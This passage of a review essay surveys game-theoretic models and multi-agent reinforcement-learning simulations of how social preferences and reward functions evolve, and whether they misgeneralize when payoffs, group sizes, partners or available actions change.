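| Defector's chance of meeting a cooperator | 25% | 50% |
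| Cooperator's average payoff | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Defector's average payoff | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Cooperator's advantage | 0.5 | −1 |

In general, the cooperator's advantage is 3 × assortment − 1. Under random matching, assortment is 0, so each agent would earn 1 more by defecting. In a simple case of reward misgeneralization, the agents still cooperate, even after learning how the new matching works, because their *κ* is still 0.5.

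The same preference still works well when payoffs change. If assortment stays at 0.5 and the benefit of cooperation falls from 3 to 1.5, the agents need a *κ* above 2/3 to cooperate, so they stop. This is the right response, because cooperators would earn 0.25 less than defectors. Alger and Weibull's result applies to a wide range of payoffs, so *homo moralis* adapts to a new game as long as it meets its own kind as often as before. In the fishing model, by contrast, the stable preference depends on the payoffs.

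Alger and Weibull take the degree of assortment as given and consider only two-player games in a very large population. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) derives assortment from the agents' own choice of partners. When preferences are hidden, agents can choose partners only by visible labels, and in every stable outcome agents with the same label match only with one another. Wang and colleagues imposed assortment directly in their simulations.

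### One preference for several games

A person does not have a separate set of feelings for every game. A dislike of inequality that helps in one kind of dealing may hurt in another, so it matters how often each occurs. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, studied agents who play two games in which one player divides a pie. In the Dictator Game, the receiver has to take what the divider offers. In the Ultimatum Game, the receiver can refuse, and then neither gets anything. Both players dislike inequality:

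utility = own share − *i* × √(divider's share − receiver's share)

The number *i* measures how strong the dislike is, and the divider can see the receiver's *i*. Chance decides who divides.

In the Dictator Game, dividers give half if their dislike of inequality, *i*, is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Those who give nothing keep more, so selection eliminates those who give half. In the Ultimatum Game, disliking inequality is an advantage. A receiver with *i* = 0.3 rejects any offer below 22% of the pie, so a divider who knows this offers 22%. Selection therefore raises *i* until, by Güth and Napel's formulas, it reaches about 0.35, where receivers get a quarter of the pie.

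Agents that evolved in the Ultimatum Game lose nothing when they play the Dictator Game. Their *i* of 0.35 is below 0.5, so as dictators they keep the whole pie despite their dislike of inequality.

This reassuring result depends on how discomfort grows with inequality. Güth and Napel also modelled a divider who barely minds a small gap but finds larger ones increasingly painful. Dictators then give away (*i* − 1)/(2*i*) of the pie once *i*, the strength of the dislike, is above 1. In the Ultimatum Game, a slightly stronger dislike now always raises fitness, so *i* keeps rising. An agent that reaches *i* = 3 there and then moves to the Dictator Game gives away a third of the pie whenever it divides, though nobody could punish it for keeping everything. Two preferences that could both be described as "dislikes inequality" can therefore fare very differently after a change of game.

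If agents can tell the two games apart and feel differently in each, selection adjusts each feeling separately. People seem to make some distinctions of this kind. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of experiments, reports that cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". Agents that cannot tell the games apart have one *i* for both. In the second version, selection can still raise *i* to 1 without any loss to dictators, because a dictator with *i* = 1 gives nothing. Selection raises it further only if the agent gains more as a receiver in Ultimatum Games than it gives away as a dictator.

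Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, gave agents the same two games and a richer preference, which the agents could not adjust to the game. It could include both a wish to repay kindness or unkindness and a concern for equal shares. The agents evolved a strong preference for reciprocity and little concern for equality as such. This is probably because reciprocity makes receivers refuse low offers in the Ultimatum Game but does not lower payoffs in the Dictator Game, where the receiver cannot repay anybody.

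Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, generated 50,000 random games with two players and two actions each. Four types of agent played all of them. One maximized its own payoff, an altruist maximized the sum of both payoffs, and a competitor maximized the difference between them. The fourth minimized regret, the gap between the payoff it got and the best payoff available against the partner's action. Agents could not see one another's preferences. Some assumed that the partner was equally likely to take either action, while others had no expectations and chose the action with the best worst case.

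Concern for others did not raise average payoffs. Among agents who thought both actions equally likely, altruists averaged 6.29 per game against partners who maximized their own payoff, competitors 6.30, and own-payoff maximizers 6.63. Minimizing regret did best, because it leads to the same choices as maximizing payoff when agents have definite expectations and works better when they have none. Among agents with no definite expectations, it was the only stable preference. When all types competed and mutation was rare, about two thirds of the population ended up minimizing regret. Regret concerns only the agent's own payoffs, so it is not a social preference. Agents were matched at random and could not see each other's preferences, which removed the two conditions that sustain concern for others, and their expectations were too crude to allow learning about a partner.

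A preference that evolved across many games is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them, and agents who hold it can switch between those games without much harm. But selection acts on average fitness, weighted by how often each game occurs. If Dictator Games are rare, losses in them hardly affect that average, and a preference that does badly in them can persist. Varied payoffs also don't prepare an agent for different partners, so *Homo moralis* can cope with a wide range of games and still lose out when the matching changes.

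### Learning with the same partner

Two agents who play together for long enough can react to each other's preferences without seeing them. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of agents that play the same game many times. A strategy sets how likely an agent is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, an agent considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner switches if the new strategy would raise its own payoff. A fair-minded learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, but gives priority to reducing the gap when they are far apart.

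McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs with random strategies in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2. Only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner in the pair was fair-minded, nearly all pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, the fair-minded learner begins to cooperate occasionally because this raises the pair's total, but it does so conditionally because its objective penalizes falling behind. Its selfish partner then learns to cooperate because doing so earns it more.

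Both motives are necessary. Learners that cared only about the total payoff learned to cooperate unconditionally, even with partners who defected, and learners that cared only about fairness got equal but low payoffs.

Selection then acted on the two ways of learning. Against either type of partner, selfish learners did better when pairs had fewer than about 20 learning steps together, and fair-minded learners did better when they had more than about 60. In between, whichever type was already common had the advantage. A fair-minded learner that evolved in long partnerships would therefore do worse than a selfish one in short partnerships, even in the same game, because its partners would leave before they had learned to cooperate.

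Selfish learning survived in games where selfish pairs already tended to reach the highest total payoff. In one version of Snowdrift, the total is highest when one player cooperates and the other defects. Selfish pairs often settle on this outcome, even though one of them always gets less. Selection depends on average payoffs, so it does not select against the unequal split.

McAvoy and colleagues also looked at data from an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program. One program was generous. The other was extortionate, meaning people could earn more by cooperating with it, but it always got a larger share. With either program, participants could earn the most money by cooperating every time. They cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only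 33.3% of the time with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared in another experiment, in which participants knew they were playing a computer.

This fits the idea that people have a concern for fairness that works on partners who can learn, and apply it even when a partner cannot. The program's strategy was fixed, so refusing to cooperate cost the participants money and could not improve the program's behaviour. But the experiment cannot show where that concern came from. The simulated contest included only two ways of learning, and the learners had an unrealistic advantage because they could calculate what both players would earn from a strategy before trying it.

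### When an AI can commit its user to cooperate

A visible commitment can also replace a visible preference. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who send AI agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do so. People are matched at random and can't see each other's preferences. Each person chooses either an unrestricted AI or a "moral" AI that can only cooperate, and their partner can see which. People can't use the moral AI to fake trustworthiness, because choosing it commits them to cooperating.

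Ao and Wu's illustration uses the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma and gives conditional cooperators an extra 3 units of utility when both players cooperate. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Below that share, everybody defects and earns 1, so selection favours neither type. The moral AI lets cooperation begin when as few as one in six people are conditional cooperators.

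When conditional cooperators make up 40% of a population, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 70% of them adopt the moral AI. Other conditional cooperators see this and cooperate with the adopters, but selfish people defect on them. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.31 on average and selfish people 2.12. Both groups' averages have risen, but selection now works against the conditional cooperators. Their share falls toward one in six, by which point nobody uses the moral AI.

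The conditional cooperators competently pursue a preference that now puts them at a disadvantage, because the AI has given them a new action. But this lacks one part of reward misgeneralization, because their preference had never raised fitness in the model. Ao and Wu simply assume that such people exist, and before the AI arrived, their preference did not affect what they earned.

When partners cannot always tell which AI they face, the moral AI is less attractive, so people stop using it sooner and more conditional cooperators remain. If the AI occasionally lets its user defect, it becomes more attractive to conditional cooperators, and selection removes more of them.

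If people can also walk away from a partner after seeing which AI that partner has chosen, there is an equilibrium in which both types use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who does not. Everyone earns 3, and selection no longer favours the selfish. But several equilibria are possible, and in some of them selfish people still earn more.

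## Simulations that evolve or search for reward functions

In most of the mathematical models, agents immediately know which action best serves their preference, but agents in simulations have to learn this by trial and error, and a single act of cooperation may take dozens of small movements. Simulations can also allow a wider range of preferences, because selection can shape a reward function with many parameters instead of a single weight.

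Wang and colleagues ran the central experiment of this kind. They let rewards evolve in two social dilemmas and varied who played with whom.

### Clean Up and Harvest

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. Five agents play at a time. Each sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it and earns 1 point for every apple it collects.

In Clean Up, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and past a critical point they stop growing. The game starts with no apples and none growing, so someone has to clean the river, for no reward, before anyone can eat.

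In Harvest, apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left stays empty. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group collects more in the long run if everyone leaves some apples unpicked.

In both games an agent can also give up 1 point to deduct 50 points from another, which lets players punish free riders.

*SocialJax* (2025), a newer collection of such games, compares what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of cooperators varies. Once enough others cooperate, an agent earns more by defecting. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector severely reduces the other players' returns.

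### The evolving reward

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the inner reward came from a small neural network. Its inputs were five scores, one for each player, which tracked how much reward that player had recently received:

score now = 0.975 × score one step ago + reward received now

An apple adds 1 to the score, and this contribution fades to half after about 27 steps. A player who eats an apple every ten steps has a score of about 4. The network then computed:

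intrinsic reward = *v*₁ × max(0, *w*₁ · *f* + *b*₁) + *v*₂ × max(0, *w*₂ · *f* + *b*₂)

Here *f* is the list of five scores, with the agent's own score first. The term *w*₁ · *f* is a weighted sum of the scores, with one weight per player. The number *b*₁ shifts the point at which this sum begins to matter, and *v*₁ determines whether a high sum raises or lowers the reward. The second half of the formula works the same way with its own weights. The reward function is therefore defined by fourteen numbers, which determine whether other players' success raises the agent's reward, lowers it or has no effect.

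Wang and colleagues also tried a version whose inputs were the rewards each player expected in the near future. It did worse and was less stable, probably because the agents had to learn to predict well before the inner reward could help them.

The population had 50 agents, and 500 games ran in parallel. Agents learned as they played. After an initial period long enough to measure fitness fairly, selection copied the fitter agents and made small random changes to their reward networks. A copy also inherited what the original agent had learned, which doesn't happen in animals.

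### Four selection regimes

The main comparison was between four regimes that differed in whether agents had a reward network, how the experimenters grouped the agents, and whose points counted as the network's fitness.

| Reward network | Matching | Fitness of the network | Result in Clean Up | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | About 0 points for the group | About 400 points for the group |
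| One per agent | Random | The agent's own points | No better than without a network | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | The agent's own points | Very high | Very high |
| One for all five players | Random | The group's total points | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

Without a reward network, agents failed to solve either dilemma. In Harvest they scored 400 points, which is what a group gets when everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

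Giving each agent its own network hardly helped when matching was random. An agent that cleaned the river fed its four partners as well as itself, and those partners could have selfish networks. Wang and colleagues found that the networks tended to become selfish under these conditions, as the theory of assortative matching predicts.

For assortative matching, the experimenters ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped agents of similar rank. In Clean Up, the ranking used the time an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, it used how far an agent's points fell below its group's average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also have ranked as cooperative.

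When Wang and colleagues used assortative matching without reward networks, groups did no better than under random matching. The agents still learned only from their own points, so they probably learned to stop cooperating even with cooperative partners. The solution required both a reward that responded to other players and a way for cooperators to meet.

In the last regime, reward networks evolved in a separate population from policies. For each game, the experimenters drew one reward network and gave it to all five players, whose policies came from different agents. They selected policies by each player's points and reward networks by the group's total. These groups did as well as groups formed by assortative matching, and as well as groups of agents that some of the same researchers had earlier designed to dislike inequality.

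In this regime, which Wang and colleagues describe as random matching, only the policies were mixed at random. Each player had the same reward function as its partners, so assortment by reward function was complete. Both successful regimes protected cooperative reward functions from selfish ones, and an agent that moved into a mixed group would lose that protection.

Groups with high totals did not always share them equally. In Harvest, groups with a shared network based on past rewards divided the apples very evenly. Shares in Clean Up were usually less equal even when the group did well, because some players can end up cleaning while others eat. Agents in Harvest also fined each other more often when each had its own network than when all five shared one based on past rewards. Each fine was 50 points, so the fines used up much of what the agents earned.

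### Different games select different rewards

Wang and colleagues then examined the parameters of the best shared networks. In Clean Up, one of the two outer weights, *v*₁ and *v*₂, had evolved to nearly zero, which left a simple reward that rose with other players' rewards. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. They suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep players from taking too many apples.

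An example with invented numbers shows how such a difference could matter. Let *S* be the sum of the five players' recent-reward scores. A network for Clean Up might pay an agent *S* at every step. A network for Harvest might instead pay:

max(0, *S*) − 2 × max(0, *S* − 20)

This inner reward rises until *S* reaches 20 and then falls, so agents learn to keep the group's harvest moderate. Suppose agents with this network start playing Clean Up, where extra cleaning would raise *S* from 20 to 30. The group would then eat 50% more apples, but each agent's inner reward would drop from 20 to 10 a step, so competent learners would leave the river dirty.

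Nobody knows whether the networks that actually evolved would fail like this. Wang and colleagues did not move any evolved reward to the other game, to a group of another size or into a population with different rewards. Their results show that selection favours different rewards in different environments, but not that a reward lowers fitness when it is moved to a new one.

If cooperative networks had earned their owners more points under random matching, selection should have spread them, but it did not. This suggests that an agent that evolved a cooperative network under assortative matching would probably do worse than a selfish agent after a switch to random matching.

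Wang and colleagues also assumed that every agent knows exactly how much reward the others receive. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) instead trains agents that cannot observe one another's rewards. But the weights on its social rewards differ by game and group size, because the researchers tuned them separately for each case.

Evolved rewards also depended on the environment in Kanagawa and Doya's predator-and-prey simulation. When food was scarcer, prey evolved a stronger dislike of seeing other prey. Another version replaced the predators with stationary pits, and an animal lost 10 units of energy each time it hit one. The animals did not evolve a fear of pits, although a loss of this size could be critical.

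Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, kept the environment the same and changed the fitness measure. Their agent played Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent could receive a reward of 0 or 1 in each of three situations: when the ball passed the opponent's paddle, while the ball was between the paddles, and when it passed the agent's own paddle. This gives eight possible reward functions, and a different one survived for each goal:

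| Fitness measure | Ball passes opponent | Ball in between | Ball passes agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points won | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Points lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of play before a point | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the goal was to lose points, the best reward function gave no reward, because an agent that learns nothing loses easily. The reward function selected for long rallies also rewarded the agent for winning a point, which ends the rally. This flaw survived selection, presumably because the ball spends far more time between the paddles than behind them.

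### Moral types among language-model agents

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in which a language model, GPT-5-mini, made each agent's decisions. Agents could gather plants, hunt alone or together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have offspring. An agent died if it ran out of health points or reached its maximum age. Every run began with eight agents, two of each moral type:

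- Universal agents care about everybody.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
- Kin-focused agents care about their relatives.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They have offspring but do not look after them.

The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
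|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, food was plentiful and agents could see each other's types. Kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. When agents had one round of communication before acting instead of two, kin-focused agents often failed to agree on joint hunts. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents did not need to judge others' types, and they survived in all four runs.

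Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable across settings and that selection works strongly against selfishness. Their counts support this only loosely. Reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones in the baseline, and a difference of one run in four could easily be luck. They also write that universal agents led when communication was limited, but reciprocal agents did better in their own counts.

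The researchers wrote each moral type into the agents' instructions, and children inherited their parent's type unchanged, so no reward function evolved in these runs. Unlike animals, all agents also had an explicit goal to survive and reproduce.

The populations did not move between settings either. Kin-focused agents disappeared in every run with limited communication, but each of those runs started with only two of them. In the baseline, a kin lineage could support itself once it was large enough, because its members cooperated with each other, so an established lineage might have survived if communication had then been limited.

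### A shortcut that was missing from the search

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, took a reward selected in one environment and gave it to new learners in another. The study involves a single agent and no social preferences, but it tests whether a selected reward still works after a change that was absent during selection.

The agent moves through small rooms that contain keys, doors and boxes. It receives a reward for finishing its task and an inner reward based on four needs. Four events relieve these needs: seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, and toggling, which means changing the state of a door or opening a box. At each step:

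- new need = old need + refill − relief if the event occurs, kept between 0 and 1
- drive = sum over the four needs of weight × need²
- intrinsic reward = drive before the step − drive after it

All four needs start each episode at 0.5. Each need has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, and these twelve numbers define a reward function.

Metoyer tested 240 candidate reward functions, 120 from CMA-ES and 120 from random search. CMA-ES samples several candidates at a time and shifts later samples toward the successful ones. A candidate's fitness was the success rate of fresh agents learning two tasks, averaged over the whole of training. This measure, which Metoyer calls the area, favors fast learning as well as final skill. Metoyer then retested the three best candidates from each method on new runs and kept one winner from each. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on the retest, possibly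 because luck had helped them the first time.

Both training tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, require the agent to pick up a key and open a door. The unseen task, KeyCorridor, has several doors, and the key is in a side room. Metoyer published the plan for the search and the statistical tests before the search began. The table gives the mean area over 20 runs.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
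|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward + novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Task reward + random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Task reward + CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Task reward + hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the unseen task, the CMA-ES winner beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the random-search winner in all three planned tests. But only 4 of the 20 agents trained with it learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all 20 trained with the hand-designed reward.

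In the hand-designed reward for KeyCorridor, Metoyer had specified which events mattered, namely picking up a key and opening the locked door. The winning CMA-ES reward function rewards the first toggle of any kind in an episode but no later ones. Opening one door was enough in the training tasks, but in KeyCorridor an agent may get this reward for opening the door to the side room and then have no further incentive to open the locked one. Metoyer offers this explanation as an untested hypothesis.

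Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the same CMA-ES reward, but changed an action that normally did nothing into a free reset that set all four needs to zero. With the reset, the mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that reliably solved the task fell from all 20 to 4.

The reset was attractive because an agent that used it on the first step immediately received all the inner reward it could collect in a whole episode. Under the selected reward formula, relieving the need for a new view at the start of an episode gives about 0.14, the first pickup 0.16, the first drop 0.24 and the first toggle 0.10, for a total of 0.64. After such a reset, picking up the key or opening the door brings no immediate inner reward, so the agent loses the guidance that had helped it learn the task.

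The reset did not exist during the search, so candidates that would have resisted it had no advantage. Some possible rewards would have resisted it, such as those whose four weights add up to less than zero, because a reset at the start then reduces the agent's reward. But candidates with positive weights on picking up and toggling tended to score higher in the search, so the weights that made a reward useful there probably also made it easy to exploit.

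Metoyer's agents averaged an inner reward of 0.637 per episode with the reset, close to the maximum, compared with 0.592 without it. Earning this reward takes little skill, since an agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press the reset about once every seven steps. The agents also failed to maximize their total reward, since they could have pressed the reset and then solved the task to receive the task reward as well. Part of the collapse was therefore a failure of learning.

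They also did worse than agents with no inner reward, whose mean area on DoorKey was 0.286. The two groups used different random seeds, and Metoyer had not planned a formal test of this difference. If the difference is real, the shortcut did more than cancel the benefit of the evolved needs. Metoyer tested the reset with only one reward function on one task.

### Rewards that carried over

Learned rewards can also survive large changes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a reward function over many simulated lifetimes. Each lifetime began with an agent that knew nothing and learned only from this inner reward. The researchers calculated how small changes to the reward function would affect the extrinsic reward an agent collected over its lifetime and adjusted the function accordingly, rather than using mutation and selection. As in the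 optimal-reward framework, they judged the reward function by how well agents that learned from it performed.

In one of their worlds, a room held three objects, A, B and C, whose values varied from one lifetime to the next. B was always worth 0 or less, and C was always worth 0 or more. A could be the best or the worst of the three. The learned reward led new agents to avoid B, try both A and C, and then return to whichever was better.

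Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents. In one test, they reversed the left-right and up-down controls. In another, they added four diagonal moves. In a third, the agents used Q-learning, although the researchers had developed the reward with a different algorithm. Agents still learned useful behaviour from the reward in all three tests. Two other methods, which pass on a learned policy instead of a reward, did poorly when the controls were reversed, because the old policy's actions now moved agents in the wrong direction.

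The reward carried over because it depended on what happened in the room, not on which button the agent pressed. Zheng and colleagues expect this to work "as long as the goal remains the same".

Both Metoyer and Zheng and colleagues gave agents actions that had not existed when the reward was formed. The diagonal moves offered new routes to the same objects, so an agent still had to reach a valuable object to collect much inner reward. The reset let an agent collect inner reward without going near the key or the door. The outcome depended on whether the inner reward still went along with success. This also explains why Metoyer's reward helped on the unseen task, KeyCorridor, where picking up keys and opening doors were still steps toward the goal.

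A reward can prepare agents for change if the same kind of change occurred while the reward was being learned. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to discourage the agent's current favourite a few episodes before each swap, and agents adapted quickly afterwards. This worked because the swaps were regular and occurred in every lifetime.

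Other habits encouraged by a learned reward could become harmful if the environment changed. In a world with one hidden goal per lifetime, the reward encouraged the agent to explore until it found the goal, then discouraged further exploration. If a better goal appeared halfway through life, the same reward might keep the agent from looking for it. Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Reusing behaviour instead of rewards

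In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolved a population of reward functions together with the policies agents learned from them. A language model wrote the reward functions as short programs. The worlds included three simulated bodies that agents learned to move and a card game with no built-in goal, in which an agent could draw, play, take back and discard cards.

Their method has no outside measure of success such as apples collected. It relies instead on a cross-fitness matrix:

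*F*[*i*, *j*] = average score of policy *i* under reward *j*

Each policy was trained on the reward with the same number, so the diagonal of the matrix shows how well each policy does on its own reward, and the other cells show how well it does on rewards it never trained on. Reward *i* survives only if policy *i* scores at least as high under it as every other policy, and higher than random behaviour. A second language-model step uses the matrix to decide which surviving rewards to modify and how.

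The survival of a reward therefore depends on the rest of the population. In one run of the card game, a policy trained on a reward for arithmetic patterns outperformed the specialist policies for several other objectives. Those specialists disappeared, although their own behaviour had not changed.

Bolouri and colleagues tested the evolved behaviours on ten card tasks that they had fixed in advance and not used during evolution. They froze 15 surviving policies and trained a new controller to choose which one should act at each step. After 10,000 training episodes, the controller had a win rate of 0.617 against agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. A tie counted as half a win, so 0.5 means equal performance.

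On five of the ten tasks, both approaches reached the same average score of 10. On the other five, for example, the controller did better at reaching a target sum but worse at building a full house. The comparison leaves out the resources used to evolve the policies.

This success is little evidence about whether an evolved reward is safe to use in a new environment. The controller learned from each new task's own reward and could ignore any policy that did not help. An agent with an evolved social preference cannot ignore that preference in the same way, because the preference determines what counts as helping. The rules of the card game also stayed the same.

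The matrix itself could still be useful for studying reward misgeneralization. Each row would be a reward, each column an environment, and each cell the fitness of fresh agents that learned from that reward in that environment. For Wang and colleagues' two games, the existing results cover the Clean Up reward in Clean Up and the Harvest reward in Harvest. Training agents with each reward in the other game would fill the remaining two cells and show how much fitness, if any, they lose compared with agents trained on the reward evolved in that game.

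## Fixed social rewards under new payoffs, group sizes and partners

Wang and colleagues did not test their evolved rewards in new games. Other researchers have kept a social reward fixed or nearly fixed while changing the payoffs, the group size or the partners. Designers set most of these rewards by hand or tuned them until the agents did well, so the results show how agents behave under a fixed social reward, but not how such a reward evolves.

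### A public-goods calculation

Willis and colleagues use a version of the earlier formula for a social preference that covers any number of players. An agent puts a weight *s* on its own payoff (1 − *w* in the earlier formula) and spreads the rest evenly over the others:

total reward = *s* × own payoff + (1 − *s*) × average payoff of the others

An agent with *s* = 1 is selfish. In a group of *n* players, an agent with *s* = 1/*n* gives every player, including itself, the same weight. The self-interest level of a game is the largest *s* at which cooperating is every agent's best choice, so agents need little concern for others to cooperate in a game with a high level.

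Their example is a public-goods game. Each of *n* players has one token and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *k*, and all the players share it equally. (Willis and colleagues use a higher factor for the first part of each contribution than for the rest, which leads some agents to contribute only in part. A single factor is enough here.) A contributed token costs its owner 1 and brings every player *k*/*n*. The contributor's own payoff therefore changes by *k*/*n* − 1, the average payoff of the others rises by *k*/*n*, and the contributor's total reward changes by:

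*s* × (*k*/*n* − 1) + (1 − *s*) × *k*/*n* = *k*/*n* − *s*

Contributing is best only when *s* is below *k*/*n*, whatever the other players do. The table shows an agent with *s* = 0.5 as the game changes.

| Situation | *k*/*n* | What the agent does | Its payoff | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 players, all with *s* = 0.5, *k* = 3 | 0.6 | Contributes | 3 | 3.4 by keeping its own token |
| 10 players, all with *s* = 0.5, *k* = 3 | 0.3 | Keeps its token | 1 | 3 if everyone contributed |
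| 5 players, all with *s* = 0.5, *k* = 2 | 0.4 | Keeps its token | 1 | 2 if everyone contributed |
| Alone among 4 free riders, *k* = 3 | 0.6 | Contributes | 0.6 | 1 by keeping its token |

If the agent's reward spread in groups of its own kind, its behavior among free riders is a clear case of reward misgeneralization. When it contributes, the free riders earn 1.6 each and its total reward is 1.1, compared with 1 when it doesn't contribute. It successfully pursues the higher reward by contributing, and so gives up 40% of the payoff it could have had.

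The group of ten is a less clear case. A member who contributed alone would earn 0.3 instead of 1, so each individual does best by keeping the token. Yet the agents do badly by their own standard, because everyone's total reward would rise from 1 to 3 if all ten contributed. Their concern for others was strong enough to solve the dilemma for five players but is too weak for ten. Whether this lowers fitness depends on what selection copies. If it copies reward functions according to the total earnings of a group that shares them, as in one of the regimes of Wang and colleagues, a function with *s* below 0.3 would do three times as well. If individuals with different rewards compete within the group, no single member could earn more with a different value of *s*. The same reasoning applies when *k* falls to 2.

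A fixed *s* can also become too generous. In a group of ten, an agent with *s* = 0.1 weights everybody equally. In a group of five, it still gives itself a weight of 0.1 but gives each of its four partners 0.225. If *k* is 0.8, the pot shrinks, but five such agents would all contribute because *k*/*n* is 0.16, which is greater than *s*. They would earn 0.8 each when they could have kept 1.

### Why the form of the preference matters in larger groups

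In these examples, *k* stayed the same as the group grew, so each player's return from a token fell. If a token instead returns 0.5 to every player, however many there are, *k*/*n* stays at 0.5 and group size makes no difference to an agent with a fixed *s*.

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, compared this version of the public-goods game with a Prisoner's Dilemma for many players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator pays a cost and creates a fixed benefit, which the other players share. The effect of group size depends on both the game and the preference:

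| Preference | Public goods, fixed return per token | Prisoner's Dilemma, shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes inequality | No effect | Less cooperation in larger groups |
| Values the group's total payoff | More cooperation in larger groups | No effect |

Suppose that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma costs $0.10 and gives the other players $0.30 to split equally, and that everyone else cooperates. Defecting saves $0.10 in a group of any size, but it puts the defector $0.40 ahead of the partner in a pair and only $0.13 ahead of each of the others in a group of eleven. A person who dislikes being ahead therefore cooperates in the pair if the weight on that dislike is above 0.25, but needs a weight above 0.77 to cooperate in the larger group.

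An agent that values the group's total payoff responds differently. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.8 to its own payoff and 0.2 to the total. In the public-goods game with a return of 0.5, contributing a token lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the total by *n*/2 − 1, so it will contribute in any group of more than six.

Barcelo and Capraro also recruited people online to play each game once. Groups of 40 contributed more to the public good than groups of four, while people in groups of eleven cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than people in pairs. Neither simple preference predicts both results, but a preference that combines the two can. So knowing that an agent cares about others isn't enough to predict what it will do in a larger group.

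### Measuring the self-interest level

No simple formula gives the self-interest level of a game in which players move around and learn, so Willis and colleagues estimated it for three such games. They first trained a single selfish agent, then added players one at a time, and finally lowered *s* in steps while training continued. They took the level to be the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. They ran each condition five times.

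In the selfish stage, all five runs of Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, kept a good harvest with two to four players. With five to seven, agents quickly ate every apple and the harvest collapsed. An agent that overharvests bears less of the later loss when there are more players. The collapse is not a failure of a social reward, because these agents were purely selfish. But the results show that a population might have little need for a social preference in this game if it lived in groups of four, and would need one in groups of five.

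Concern for others then restored the harvest with seven players:

| Game | Players | Self-interest level | Group total at the level | Group total one step more selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 540 | 295 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,613 | 4,173 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None | – | – |

An agent with an *s* of 0.29 values its own reward 2.5 times as much as any one partner's, and an agent with an *s* of 0.25 values its own twice as much.

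Judging by these numbers, a weight suited to one of the first two games would probably also do fairly well in the other. Agents with *s* = 0.25 collected 510 in Commons Harvest, close to the best total. Agents with *s* = 0.29 collected about 10% less than the best total in Clean Up, and even that difference is uncertain because there were only five runs. But the agents trained separately in each game, so the comparison leaves out any habits an agent would bring from one game to the other.

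When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had never met other players, and so had not learned to be selfish in a group, cooperation also emerged at an *s* slightly above the measured level, though more slowly. Whether agents with the same reward cooperate might therefore depend on what they had learned before.

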